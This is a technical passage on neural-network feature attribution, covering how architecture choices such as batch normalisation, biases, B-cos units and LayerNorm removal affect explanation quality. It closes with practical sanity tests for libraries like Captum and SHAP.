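The additional detail might still be useful to someone who wants to know how the network uses its memory. But MambaLIFT's scores for internal mechanisms didn't predict how the output changes when those mechanisms are reset. Kakati and Puhan returned individual mechanisms to their reference values and compared the change in output with the scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the input content, −0.09 for the selection factors and −0.11 for memory, even though the scores added up almost perfectly to the difference being explained.

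Preserving the total score didn't determine the map either. Two other ways of carrying the score back through the state kept the total exactly the same, but their maps had correlations of 0.94 and 0.54 with the standard map.

### Does covering the operations cover the architecture?

The idea behind HiLRP is a good way to make LRP run. Nishankar and colleagues added no new rules when they applied it to CrossViT, whose two branches attend to each other's tokens, and the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98% of images. MambaLRP also supports the idea, perhaps more than HiLRP's developers claim. Once the selection factors are fixed, a state-space model contains only weighted sums and operations that HiLRP already covers. Users need a fifth rule only if they want those factors to receive scores.

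The resulting map may still not be useful, as MobileViT-v2 shows. Nishankar and colleagues place this network outside their four kinds because of its depthwise convolutions, its channel gates and a normalisation layer that averages over the whole image. Yet by their own definitions, depthwise convolutions are linear maps, channel gates are gates, and the normalisation layer is a subtraction followed by a division. They tried the obvious extension of their LayerNorm rule, which treats the average as a constant, but it made localisation worse without improving the total. A network can therefore consist entirely of familiar operations and still need a rule that nobody has worked out.

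The kind of operation doesn't determine which rule to use, either. For a product, at least two rules preserve the total, and token B's score depends on which one is used. The γ-rule also requires choosing a value for γ. HiLRP generally uses 0.25, but EfficientViT's convolutions needed 0.05. On EfficientViT-B2, the total became much too large when γ was close to zero.

HiLRP's developers produced the evidence for it and chose how to judge it. They rejected a common faithfulness measure because every method's average score lay between −0.07 and 0.09, well within the typical variation between images of 0.23. Since these are averages over 100 images, they should have been compared with the standard error, which would be about 0.02, though the differences are still very small. One of the two measures they prefer is whether the importance scores add up to the output, which their rules are designed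 to achieve. Agreement with Shapley values is a fairer test, but they applied it to only three of the networks.

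## How network design changes the quality of explanations

A method may explain one network better than another even when it handles every layer correctly, because changing a component also changes what the network learns. The usual test removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the output falls. It can't measure this difference between networks, because outputs that are twice as large also fall twice as far, even when the explanations are equally good.

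In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) designed the in-domain single-deletion score, a test without this problem. They used it to compare 23 methods and a range of ImageNet classifiers.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

In the first step, Hesse and colleagues divide each image into 16 square patches and fine-tune the network for 30 epochs. Half the training images are intact, and the other half have one random patch set to zero. The training data then includes images with deleted patches, which reduces the missingness bias that affects occlusion.

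Next, they delete each of the 16 patches of a test image in turn and record how far the logit of the target class falls (the logit is the output before the softmax). They also add up the method's scores within each patch. The result for the image is the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{P(P^2-1)}$$

Here $P$ is the number of patches and $d_m$ is the difference between patch $m$'s two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Suppose an image has only four patches, deleting each one lowers the logit by 5, 2, 1 and −1 respectively, and the method scores them 3, 4, 1 and 0. The method swaps the first two patches, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The final score is the average over all test images. A score of 1 means the method always ranks the patches correctly, and a score of 0 means its ranking is no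 better than chance.

Networks with different output scales can be compared by ranking the drops in output, because multiplying a network's outputs by ten multiplies every drop by ten but leaves the ranks unchanged. The patches are deleted at random, so their positions carry no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and produced a slightly different network. Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the predicted probability of the target class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It did affect the ranking of methods, though. Grad-CAM beat the best version of IG by 0.342 to 0.261 without fine-tuning, but IG was slightly ahead with it.

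| Method | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | BagNet-33 | 0.797 |
| The network's own map | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 |
| IG, random-noise baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.236 |
| IG, zero baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.196 |
| Input×Gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.070 |
| Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad | ResNet-50 | −0.005 |

The best general-purpose method on ResNet-50 therefore ranks the patches only a little better than chance. The first two networks in the table are designed to be explainable. BagNet-33 classifies 33-pixel-wide windows of the image and averages their evidence for each class, so its map shows where that evidence came from.

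### Which networks are harder to explain

Hesse and colleagues ran several methods on each network and called a design better if most of the methods scored higher on it.

Methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and higher on ResNet-50 than on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and almost all methods did worse on a wider ResNet-50. Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised the score of every method examined. Removing the remaining biases raised the scores of almost all methods further.

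Before fine-tuning, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.1% with batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation lowered this only slightly, to 75.8%, but also removing the biases lowered it to 73.5%.

Across all the networks, the best score tended to be lower when accuracy was higher. This supports the commonly claimed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the loss of accuracy varies a lot. After fine-tuning, the B-cos ResNet-50 was about one point less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, and BagNet-33 was more than eight points less accurate. Adding depth lowered the score more than adding width did for the same gain in accuracy.

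Almost every method scored higher when used to explain the logit rather than the softmax probability, and switching to the logit takes no extra effort.

### Did batch normalisation cause the difference?

Hesse and colleagues state on the study's poster that batch normalisation and bias terms "impair attribution quality". The evidence suggests this but doesn't establish the cause.

For Input×Gradient and IG at least, the difference must come from the networks themselves rather than from a failure to merge the batch-normalisation layers, because merging doesn't change these methods' scores. But Hesse and colleagues compared separately trained networks, and the ResNet-50 without batch normalisation uses a special initialisation called Fixup. They repeated the test with five random seeds and got almost identical scores, but the seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so two ResNet-50s of the same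 design might still score differently if each were trained from scratch. The strongest support comes from VGG-16, where removing batch normalisation and biases again raised the scores of almost all methods.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the effect may arise because removing batch normalisation also removes its shifts, which act as hidden biases, or because the normalisation itself does harm. Training a network whose normalisation layers only rescale their inputs would help to distinguish between these two causes.

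Biases can distort explanations that use hidden layers. Grabska-Barwińska points out that a bias lets a network represent a quantity with a hidden unit whose activation falls as the quantity rises. For example, a network can compute $x$ as $10 - \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - x)$ for $x$ below 10. At $x = 3$, the hidden unit has an activation of 7 and a gradient of −1. Their product is −7, although the output is 3, and Grad-CAM would set this negative product to zero. Without biases, a single ReLU unit can only pass on a positive $x$ through a positive weight, so the product has the right sign.

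Her experiments suggest that the effect depends on how much the network relies on its biases. When she removed the biases from a trained VGG-16 without batch normalisation, its performance recovered fully and its maps barely changed, whereas ResNet-50's signed maps became more accurate. This is closer to a causal test because she compared each network with a modified copy of itself.

The score also measures only one kind of explainability. It deletes one patch at a time, so it ignores interactions between patches. Hesse and colleagues accept this because any explanation has to simplify the network, but it can penalise a network for using redundant evidence. Compare two networks with three patches, each with a value of 1:

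$$f = 2a + 2b + c, \qquad g = 4\min(1, a+b) + c$$

Both networks output 5, and IG from a baseline of zero gives the patches scores of 2, 2 and 1 in each. In the first network, deleting the patches one at a time lowers the output by 2, 2 and 1, so the rank correlation with the IG scores is 1, the best possible result. In the second, either $a$ or $b$ is enough on its own, so the output falls by 0, 0 and 1, and the correlation is −1, the worst possible.

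This could explain part of the results. Hesse and colleagues also report accuracy when the most damaging patch is missing from each image. The table's last column shows how far accuracy falls.

| Network (after fine-tuning) | Intact images | Worst patch deleted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55% | 43.42% | 27.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | 53.97% | 22.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78% | 57.52% | 21.26 |
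| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47% | 57.68% | 20.79 |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.14% | 49.34% | 25.80 |
| The same, also without biases | 73.28% | 48.05% | 25.23 |
| VGG-16 | 72.07% | 46.31% | 25.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.74% | 64.55% | 18.19 |
| BagNet-33 | 68.37% | 55.21% | 13.16 |

In every design comparison except the removal of the remaining biases, the network with the higher single-deletion score also loses more accuracy when a patch is missing. So a deeper network may score lower partly because it can use other evidence when a patch is missing, which leaves only small differences between patches to rank. This ability is useful in a classifier, but it would make the network harder to summarise with one number per patch.

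BagNet-33 doesn't fit this pattern, since it loses the least accuracy and scores the highest. A single-deletion test suits it almost perfectly because its output is an average over small windows, so patches interact only where a window crosses a border between them.

The comparisons also provide little evidence about individual activation functions. ViT-B/16 differs from ResNet-50 in having GELU, layer normalisation and attention, and any of these could lower its score.

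### Networks without biases

Developers who train their own network can design it to suit the explanation method. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the bias term from every layer, so that one gradient calculation gives exactly the same scores as Integrated Gradients (IG).

If a network has no biases and uses only ReLU and ordinary pooling between its linear layers, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α too:

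$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. The gradient is therefore constant along IG's path from zero, so its average is its value at the input, and IG reduces to Input×Gradient.

In the small ReLU unit from the beginning, the two methods disagreed because the bias kept the unit inactive for the first quarter of the path. Without the bias, the unit is active along the whole path, and both methods give 6 and −2.

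The proof also covers networks where multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, for any $k \geq 1$. IG then equals Input×Gradient divided by $k$. For the box, $k = 3$, so each Input×Gradient score of 24 becomes an IG score of 8.

Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. The right-hand columns show how much Input×Gradient differed from IG, relative to the size of the scores.

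| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Difference from IG with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest outputs, so the loss of accuracy looks smaller by this measure. The later study's 2.3-point loss for ResNet-50 was measured in ordinary accuracy.

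The main benefit of the bias-free method is speed. This matters because some developers penalise a network during training for relying on unwanted features, which requires importance scores at every step. For ResNet-50 on a single graphics card, an approximation to integrated gradients (IG) that averages 32 samples needed about 130 times as much computing time as the bias-free method.

The scores are no better than IG's. On AlexNet, IG did slightly worse after the biases were removed. One test blurred the least important pixels first and averaged the network's accuracy as more were blurred. The average was 25.2 with biases and 21.8 without, while random rankings gave 14.1 and 13.5 respectively. The AlexNet result doesn't support the later finding that removing biases improves explanations, though the two studies used different tests.

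The design rules out GELU, SiLU and the shifts in batch normalisation. The network must output zero for an input of zero, and the shortcut works only with a baseline of zero. A useful side effect is that reducing an image's contrast scales all the outputs equally, so the predicted class stays the same.

### B-cos networks

Even without biases, the linear function that summarises a network for one input can look like noise. *B-cos Networks* (2022) tackles this by replacing each linear unit with one that responds strongly only when its input points in the same direction as its weights:

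$$y = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\cos(x,w)$ measures how well the input and weights align. With $B = 1$, the unit is linear. With $B = 2$, a common choice for images, training pushes the weights toward patterns that occur in the input.

Take $\hat w = (1, 0)$ and $B = 2$. An input of $(5, 0)$ is aligned with $\hat w$ and gives an output of 5. An input of $(3, 4)$ has the same length but a cosine of 0.6, so the output is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. To explain this output, the method treats the cosine as a constant, which leaves a linear function with weights $(0.6, 0)$. The scores are therefore 1.8 and 0, which add up to the output.

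Such explanations are faithful by design only in a limited sense, although developers describe them that way. The second input has a score of 0, yet setting it to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3. LRP makes the same error in layer normalisation when it holds the denominator fixed. B-cos networks also hold attention weights fixed and use the identity rule for GELU.

This may be why B-cos networks do much better on some tests than on others. In the grid pointing game, researchers arrange images of different classes in a grid and measure how much of the positive score for a class falls on the image of that class. B-cos explanations are nearly perfect by this measure. In the single-deletion test, the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314, only 0.06 above the best method on an ordinary ResNet-50.

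The early B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet for its best model, but a significant drop in accuracy compared with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert a trained network by removing its biases, setting $B$ to 2 and fine-tuning it.

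| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Five of the twelve networks were more accurate after conversion, but they had received up to 90 more epochs of training than the originals. The ResNet-50 with newer weights had already been trained for longer and with a better procedure, and it lost 3.6 points. That is probably a fairer estimate of how much accuracy a well-trained network loses in conversion.

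Arya and colleagues also tested the effect of biases during conversion, starting both versions from the same trained ResNet-18, a control that the 2024 comparison of ResNet-50s lacked. Without biases, 87.6% of the positive score fell on the right image in the grid, compared with 47.2% with them, and accuracy was slightly higher. But the explanation leaves out the biases' share of the output, so keeping them makes the calculation incomplete as well as changing the network. Repeating the test with a method that remains complete when there are biases, such as IG, would show how much of the gain comes from the network.

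### Are converted networks easier for every method?

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos models while fine-tuning them to classify text. BERT's accuracy fell by about 1 point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.21 points on IMDB film reviews.

They masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Higher values are better.

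| Method | News: ordinary BERT | News: B-cos BERT | IMDB: ordinary BERT | IMDB: B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 15.28 | 26.89 | 18.29 | 61.74 |
| LIME | 44.95 | 57.99 | 51.45 | 70.05 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 43.96 | 15.90 | 58.29 | 35.95 |
| B-cos's own explanation | – | 64.22 | – | 75.33 |

The B-cos explanation did best, but the conversion didn't help every method. Input×Gradient and LIME improved, while sampled Shapley values became much worse. The comparison between networks is also uncertain, because a fall in probability depends on how confident each network is. Comparing methods within B-cos BERT avoids this problem. LIME did far better there than sampled Shapley values, even though both work by removing tokens, so how each method samples and replaces tokens may matter a great deal.

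Wang and colleagues conclude that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful than the alternatives, but their table includes an exception. In a text version of the grid pointing game on IMDB, sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT scored 71.29, compared with 70.27 for the B-cos explanation.

### Removing layer normalisation from language models

Developers can also train a language model to work without layer normalisation, which can't be merged into neighbouring layers as it stands. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for the smallest GPT-2 model by training it on 500 million tokens of text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

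They replace the denominator in each normalisation layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tune the model after each replacement so that it can recover. Replacing all the denominators at once breaks the model permanently. Each normalisation layer is then linear, so an engineer can merge it into its neighbouring layers, as with batch normalisation.

Baroni and colleagues then tested two methods that score a model's internal components. The first, direct logit attribution, estimates how much a component contributes directly to the output while holding the denominator of the final normalisation fixed. They compared its estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the effect of subtracting each head's contribution. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.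 In the model without normalisation, the error was necessarily zero because there was no denominator to change. The 49% is more informative because it shows how inaccurate a fixed denominator can be in a real model.

The second method was attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that relevance patching improves on. Removing normalisation didn't make it more accurate, even in the residual stream, where Nanda had attributed its errors to layer normalisation. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities are probably responsible. The result also casts some doubt on whether layer normalisation explains much of relevance patching's advantage over gradients, although the relevance patching experiments covered more models and other components.

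Removing normalisation reduces performance only slightly on most text. On a filtered test set, the models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with normalisation. On the unfiltered set, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09.

The models also work differently inside. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to several times the size of the others, but after the removal it stayed at a moderate size. Certain neurons that regulate the model's confidence stopped having any effect. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution when using these models as stand-ins for the originals.

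### Explaining a network that someone else trained

Most people who need an explanation did not train the network and can't change it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model, or a patient who questions a diagnosis, needs to know why that particular network gave its answer. A converted copy of that network may give the same answer for different reasons.

Conversion does help an organisation that has the weights and suitable training data, and is free to deploy the converted network in place of the original. The explanation then describes the network in use. Arya and colleagues found that a converted network often reaches the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch, and does so up to nine times faster, though conversion did not speed up training for the two largest vision transformers with convolutional first layers.

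Another option is to change only the training procedure. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly replace the features with the lowest gradients and train the network to give nearly the same output without them. This makes gradient maps cleaner, but training on CIFAR-10 took more than three times as long (124 epochs of 75 seconds instead of 118 epochs of 24 seconds). Users who have only an existing network can't apply this method either.

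If users can choose between two ready-made classifiers that are about equally accurate, the shallower one or the one without batch normalisation is a reasonable first choice, provided they test the explanations on both. The best explanation method may also depend on the network. Hesse and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to do best on networks that were easier to explain, while IG with a random-noise baseline tended to do best on harder ones. They suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simple network, whereas a more complex one requires a method that takes the whole network into account.

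## Testing a method on a new network before relying on it

Most of the errors described so far produce heatmaps that look fine, so looking at the map is a poor test. The seven tests below run roughly from least to most effort. This order also makes failures easier to trace. For example, a network still in training mode may give scores that change from run to run, and a user who doesn't check for this first could waste a day looking for a faulty propagation rule.

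| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the same inputs twice, alone and in different batches | Dropout or batch normalisation left in training mode | Any fault that repeats exactly |
| 2. Compare outputs before and after rewriting the network | Faulty merging | Wrong propagation rules |
| 3. Compare the network's operations with the software's list of rules | Missing rules | Rules that exist but don't suit the network |
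| 4. Add up the scores at every layer | Score lost or duplicated on the way down | Score given to the wrong input |
| 5. Explain two equivalent versions of the network | Dependence on how the engineer wrote the code | Errors that both versions share |
| 6. Delete inputs, or sample Shapley values | Scores with the wrong sign or order | Errors smaller than the noise from deletion |
| 7. Randomise the weights | Maps that ignore part of the network | Nearly everything else |

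### One unit for all seven tests

A single unit can show what each test does. It has inputs $(1, 1)$ and weights $(2, -1)$, followed by the negative-scale batch-normalisation layer from the merging example and then SiLU. Merging gives weights $(-2, 1)$ and a bias of 3, so the sum is 2 and the output is $2\,\sigma(2) = 1.762$.

| Treatment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
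| Merge, then identity rule | −1.762 | 0.881 | 2.642 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| Input×Gradient, counting the bias | −2.182 | 1.091 | 3.272 | 2.182 | 1.762 |
| Skip the normalisation, then z⁺ rule | 1.762 | 0 | – | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| IG from zero | −2.192 | 1.096 | – | −1.096 | −1.096 |

IG has a different correct total because its scores measure the change in output from the baseline, where the unit outputs 2.858. The third treatment's total is exactly right, even though it gives $x_1$ a positive score and every other treatment gives it a negative one.

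### Repeatable scores and unchanged outputs

Users should run the earlier checks for training mode on the importance scores as well as the network's outputs, because explanation software may build batches that users never see.

Captum, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch, computes DeepLIFT by running the input and the reference together as one batch. In training mode, a batch-normalisation layer computes its mean and standard deviation from that pair. In the small unit, the weighted sum is 1 for the input and 0 for a reference of zero. The layer standardises these to 1 and −1. The output for the input is still 1.762, by coincidence, but the output for the reference is 3.928 instead of 2.858, so checking only the output for the input would not reveal the error.

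Wrong preprocessing also gives repeatable results. Nishankar and colleagues warn that applying ImageNet's standardisation to the inputs of a model trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 severely reduces its accuracy and invalidates every map. Measuring accuracy on a few hundred labelled images catches this mistake.

If the software rewrites the network, the next step is to test whether its outputs stay the same. Nishankar and colleagues ran this test on CrossViT and on the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and the largest difference in outputs was below one millionth. In the small unit, a faulty merge that does not account for the negative scale fails the test because it gives 3.928 instead of 1.762. The test needs varied inputs, because at the input $(1, 2)$ the weighted sum is zero, so the scale has no effect and the faulty merge passes.

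Some libraries reduce the risk of merging layers incorrectly. According to Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the library's merging function only combines batch normalisation with a preceding layer if that layer's activation function is linear, so users can't accidentally merge across a ReLU with it.

Matching outputs do not show that the propagation rules are correct. LXT, a library of LRP rules for transformers, replaces ordinary functions with versions that behave identically in the forward pass and differ only in the backward pass. The outputs therefore match even if a rule written this way is wrong.

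### What software does when it has no rule

The user should next compare the operations in the network with the rules in the software. According to Captum's *DeepLift* page, the implementation supports only "a limited number of non-linear activations". The source code lists twelve types of layer: ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, softplus, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and three kinds of max-pooling. Captum also has rules for many operations that programmers write as function calls, including products, quotients, exponentials and matrix multiplication.

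SiLU and layer normalisation are on neither list, so the code uses the ordinary gradient for them and gives no error or warning about the missing rule. Captum prints a warning on every run, but it concerns only the temporary code that Captum attaches to the activation functions.

In the small unit, this fallback is hard to notice. With a reference of zero, it gives scores of −2.182 and 1.091, and their total of −1.091 is so close to the correct −1.096 that the difference looks like rounding. SiLU is nearly straight between the reference sum of 3 and the actual sum of 2, so its slope at one end approximates the average slope well. At the input $(2, 1)$, the sum falls from 3 to 0, where SiLU bends. The fallback then gives −2 and 0.5, a total of −1.5, but the output changes by −2.858.

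The scores also depend on how the programmer wrote the activation function. If the code contains the product $z\,\sigma(z)$ instead of PyTorch's SiLU layer, Captum applies its rules for sigmoids and products. The scores at $(2, 1)$ become −3.810 and 0.953, which add up correctly. Other operations follow the same pattern:

| Operation | Version with DeepLIFT rules in Captum | Version that gets ordinary gradients |
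|---|---|---|
| SiLU | Product of $z$ and its sigmoid | PyTorch's SiLU layer |
| Normalisation within a token | RMSNorm written with a square, a reciprocal square root and a product | PyTorch's LayerNorm layer |
| Attention | Two matrix products with a softmax between them | PyTorch's single combined attention function |

Captum raises an error if a network uses the same ReLU object twice, as ResNet code often does, even though the reuse is mathematically harmless. The error occurs because Captum stores the activations on the object and deletes them after the first use. Creating a separate object for each use avoids this. Reusing a SiLU object causes no error, because Captum attaches nothing to it.

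By default, Captum replaces the DeepLIFT ratio with the gradient only when a unit's input is within $10^{-10}$ of its reference value. This threshold can be too small, because in the softplus example 32-bit rounding already distorted the ratio at a difference of one millionth. Users can raise the threshold through the `eps` setting.

Tools differ in how they handle a layer they don't support. Captum's *LRP* page describes a decomposition with a rule for each layer, and the implementation has generally stopped with an error when a layer had no rule. SHAP's DeepExplainer computes DeepLIFT-style scores and averages them over a set of background examples. For PyTorch models, it has generally printed a warning naming the unrecognised layer and then used the ordinary gradient, so a script that suppresses warnings hides the substitution. Because this behaviour can change between releases, it is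 worth running the installed version on a small network that contains the layer in question.

Julia-XAI checks by default whether a model is compatible with LRP and prints a summary if it isn't. An R package documented under the title *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)* offers a rule called "pass" that ignores batch normalisation in the backward pass. Combined with the z⁺ rule, it is the third treatment of the small unit, which gives $x_1$ the wrong sign, so a layer can have a rule in the software and still get the wrong scores.

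### Adding up the scores at every layer

The attributions should sum to the value the method guarantees, which is the output for the identity rule and the change in output from the baseline for IG and DeepLIFT. Captum can return any difference, which it calls the convergence delta, but the user has to request it.

Checking the total of the scores at each layer shows where an error enters. In the small unit, the total above SiLU is the output, 1.762, for both the identity rule and Input×Gradient. Below SiLU, the total is still 1.762 with the identity rule but 2.182 with Input×Gradient, so the error enters at SiLU. Input×Gradient isn't guaranteed to give a correct total for SiLU. Because the total is wrong, its scores can't serve as shares of the output, though they still describe the effect of very small changes.

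The sum must also include the biases. The identity rule's scores for the two inputs alone add up to −0.881, so someone who left out the bias would wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

The acceptable range needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes an error that his check missed because it had only a lower limit. He measured how much each attention head and feed-forward layer of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct contributed to an internal direction associated with refusing a request. The contributions should have added up to the actual value along that direction, a ratio of 1, but they came to 3.05 times that value. The check required only a ratio of at least 0.90.

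The cause was the position of the normalisation layers. Llama and Qwen models normalise the input to each block and add the block's raw output to the residual stream. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalise the block's output before adding it. The standard attribution uses the raw outputs, so it leaves out that normalisation in the OLMo models.

If two parts of a block write 3 and 4 to different features, RMSNorm shrinks these values to 0.849 and 1.131, so using the raw values overstates both by a factor of 3.5. Multiplying each part's output by the same factors that RMSNorm applied to the whole block removes this error exactly.

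With this correction, the ratio for OLMo-3 was 0.9999. The correction also changed the relative importance of the components, because each block has its own normalisation factors; the feed-forward layers' share rose from 0.23 to 0.384. Reblitz-Richardson now accepts only ratios between 0.90 and 1.10. He demonstrated the error on one model and on internal components rather than input features, but the explanation applies to any attribution that leaves out a normalisation layer.

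A ratio is useless when the correct total is close to zero. At the input $(2, 1)$ the small unit outputs exactly 0, so any error gives an infinite ratio. Checking the absolute difference as well avoids this.

### Why a heatmap on the object is not enough

Some users check only whether the heatmap falls on the object, but this can't replace the sum check. Scores of 5, −2 and −3 for three regions add up to zero and still have an obvious maximum. This is how AttnLRP's maps could add up to zero on four vision transformers and still usually peak on the object. Nishankar and colleagues warn that the usual localisation measures can't distinguish such a map from a valid one.

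Nishankar and colleagues also scored a fixed bright spot in the middle of every picture, to check how far large, central objects make localisation easy. The spot beat every real method on average precision and overlap, two measures that compare the whole map with the object's outline or box. They recommend reporting such a control next to any localisation score.

A fairer measure takes the share of the score that falls on the object and subtracts the share of the image that the object covers. If an object fills 60% of the image and receives 66% of the score, the map is only 6 percentage points better than one that spreads its score evenly. This still assumes that the network uses the object. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, an accurate map should do poorly on this measure.

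### Two versions of the same network

The sum check passed the third treatment of the small unit. Explaining two equivalent versions of the network exposes it:

| Treatment | Normalisation separate | Normalisation merged |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule, skipping any separate normalisation | 1.762, 0 | 0, 1.762 |
| Input×Gradient | −2.182, 1.091 | −2.182, 1.091 |
| IG from zero | −2.192, 1.096 | −2.192, 1.096 |

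The z⁺ scores swap places between the two versions, although both compute the same function. Input×Gradient passes this test because the two versions have the same slope, even though its scores added up to the wrong total in the previous test.

The easiest way to create a second version of the network is to merge batch normalisation. If the network has none, the user can write an activation function by hand, as with SiLU in Captum, or insert a pair of linear layers that cancel each other. IG should give the same scores for both versions, to within rounding. With an LRP rule that favours positive contributions, some difference between the versions is normal, and the size of that difference shows how much of the map depends on the network's layout.

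A related test changes the input instead of the network. If moving the picture by a few pixels only shifts the positions of the network's activations, the map should move with the picture. Nishankar and colleagues tried this on Swin, which divides images into fixed windows, by shifting images by whole windows. The internal activations changed slightly. HiLRP's maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. This is evidence only of stability, since a map that doesn't depend on the network could also move with the picture.

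### Comparing the scores with deletion

The tests so far check the calculation. To check whether the scores reflect what the inputs do, the user has to change the inputs. In the small unit, deleting $x_1$ changes the output by +2.166, and deleting $x_2$ changes it by −1.031. So $x_1$ was lowering the output, and the positive score it received from the third treatment is wrong.

The other scores have the right signs but don't match the deletion effects exactly, because the methods treat SiLU's curve differently. For $x_1$, the identity rule gives −1.762, IG gives −2.192, and the Shapley value is −2.147. A difference of this size doesn't indicate a bug, but a reversed sign on an important input usually needs an explanation.

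Real inputs have too many features to compare one by one, so researchers use summary measures. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compares several of these measures on eight datasets.

| Measure | Procedure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, highest first | Remove the highest-scoring pixels step by step and average the output | The top of the ranking |
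| Deletion, lowest first | The same, starting with the lowest-scoring pixels | The bottom of the ranking |
| Insertion | Add pixels to a blank image in order of score | The top or the bottom, depending on the order |
| Sensitivity-n | Remove random sets of n pixels and correlate the fall in output with the sum of their scores | All the scores |

Sensitivity-n normally uses sets of one size. The small unit has only three possible sets (either input alone, or both together), so here we have to mix sizes. The correlation is almost exactly 1 for the identity rule and −0.94 for the third treatment.

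The measures don't agree with one another. Gevaert and colleagues found that the measures seem to capture different properties, and that results from one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. They also cite earlier work in which the choice of replacement value and the order of removal strongly affected the results. When measuring deletion, they remove at most 15% of the pixels, because an image resembles the training data less as more of it is removed. A user should therefore run the comparison on their own network and data, with at least two replacement values.

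### When deletion has little to measure

Deletion tests rely on changes in the output, but some networks' outputs hardly change when part of the input is missing. Suppose removing the most important region of an image lowers the output by 0.05, and removing an irrelevant one lowers it by 0.01. If the edges of the blank patch shift the output by 0.1 in a random direction, the test ranks the two regions mostly by chance, and a perfect explanation would score little better than a random one.

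Nishankar and colleagues rejected faithfulness correlation, a measure similar to Sensitivity-n, and they explain its near-zero averages in this way. Their explanation is plausible, but a low average could also mean that most of the methods were bad.

Using the softmax probability creates the same problem in a confident network. With two classes and a difference of 10 between their logits, the probability of the leading class is 99.995%. If deleting a region reduces the difference to 8, the probability is still 99.966%. A reduction of the same size from 1 to −1 would lower the probability from 73% to 27%. The logit is a better measure, and Gevaert and colleagues use it.

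Before comparing methods, a user should check whether the test can distinguish a good map from a bad one. Reblitz-Richardson recommends running any such measurement on a case with a known answer. In one of his tests, directions in the category he was looking for scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score in that test therefore couldn't show that a direction was unrelated.

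For a deletion test, a random map can serve as the bad case and occlusion as the good case, with occlusion using a different replacement value from the test. If the two get similar results, the test can't be used to judge other methods either. Removing larger regions may help. Fine-tuning on images with missing patches, as in the in-domain single-deletion score, may also help, but the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned network.

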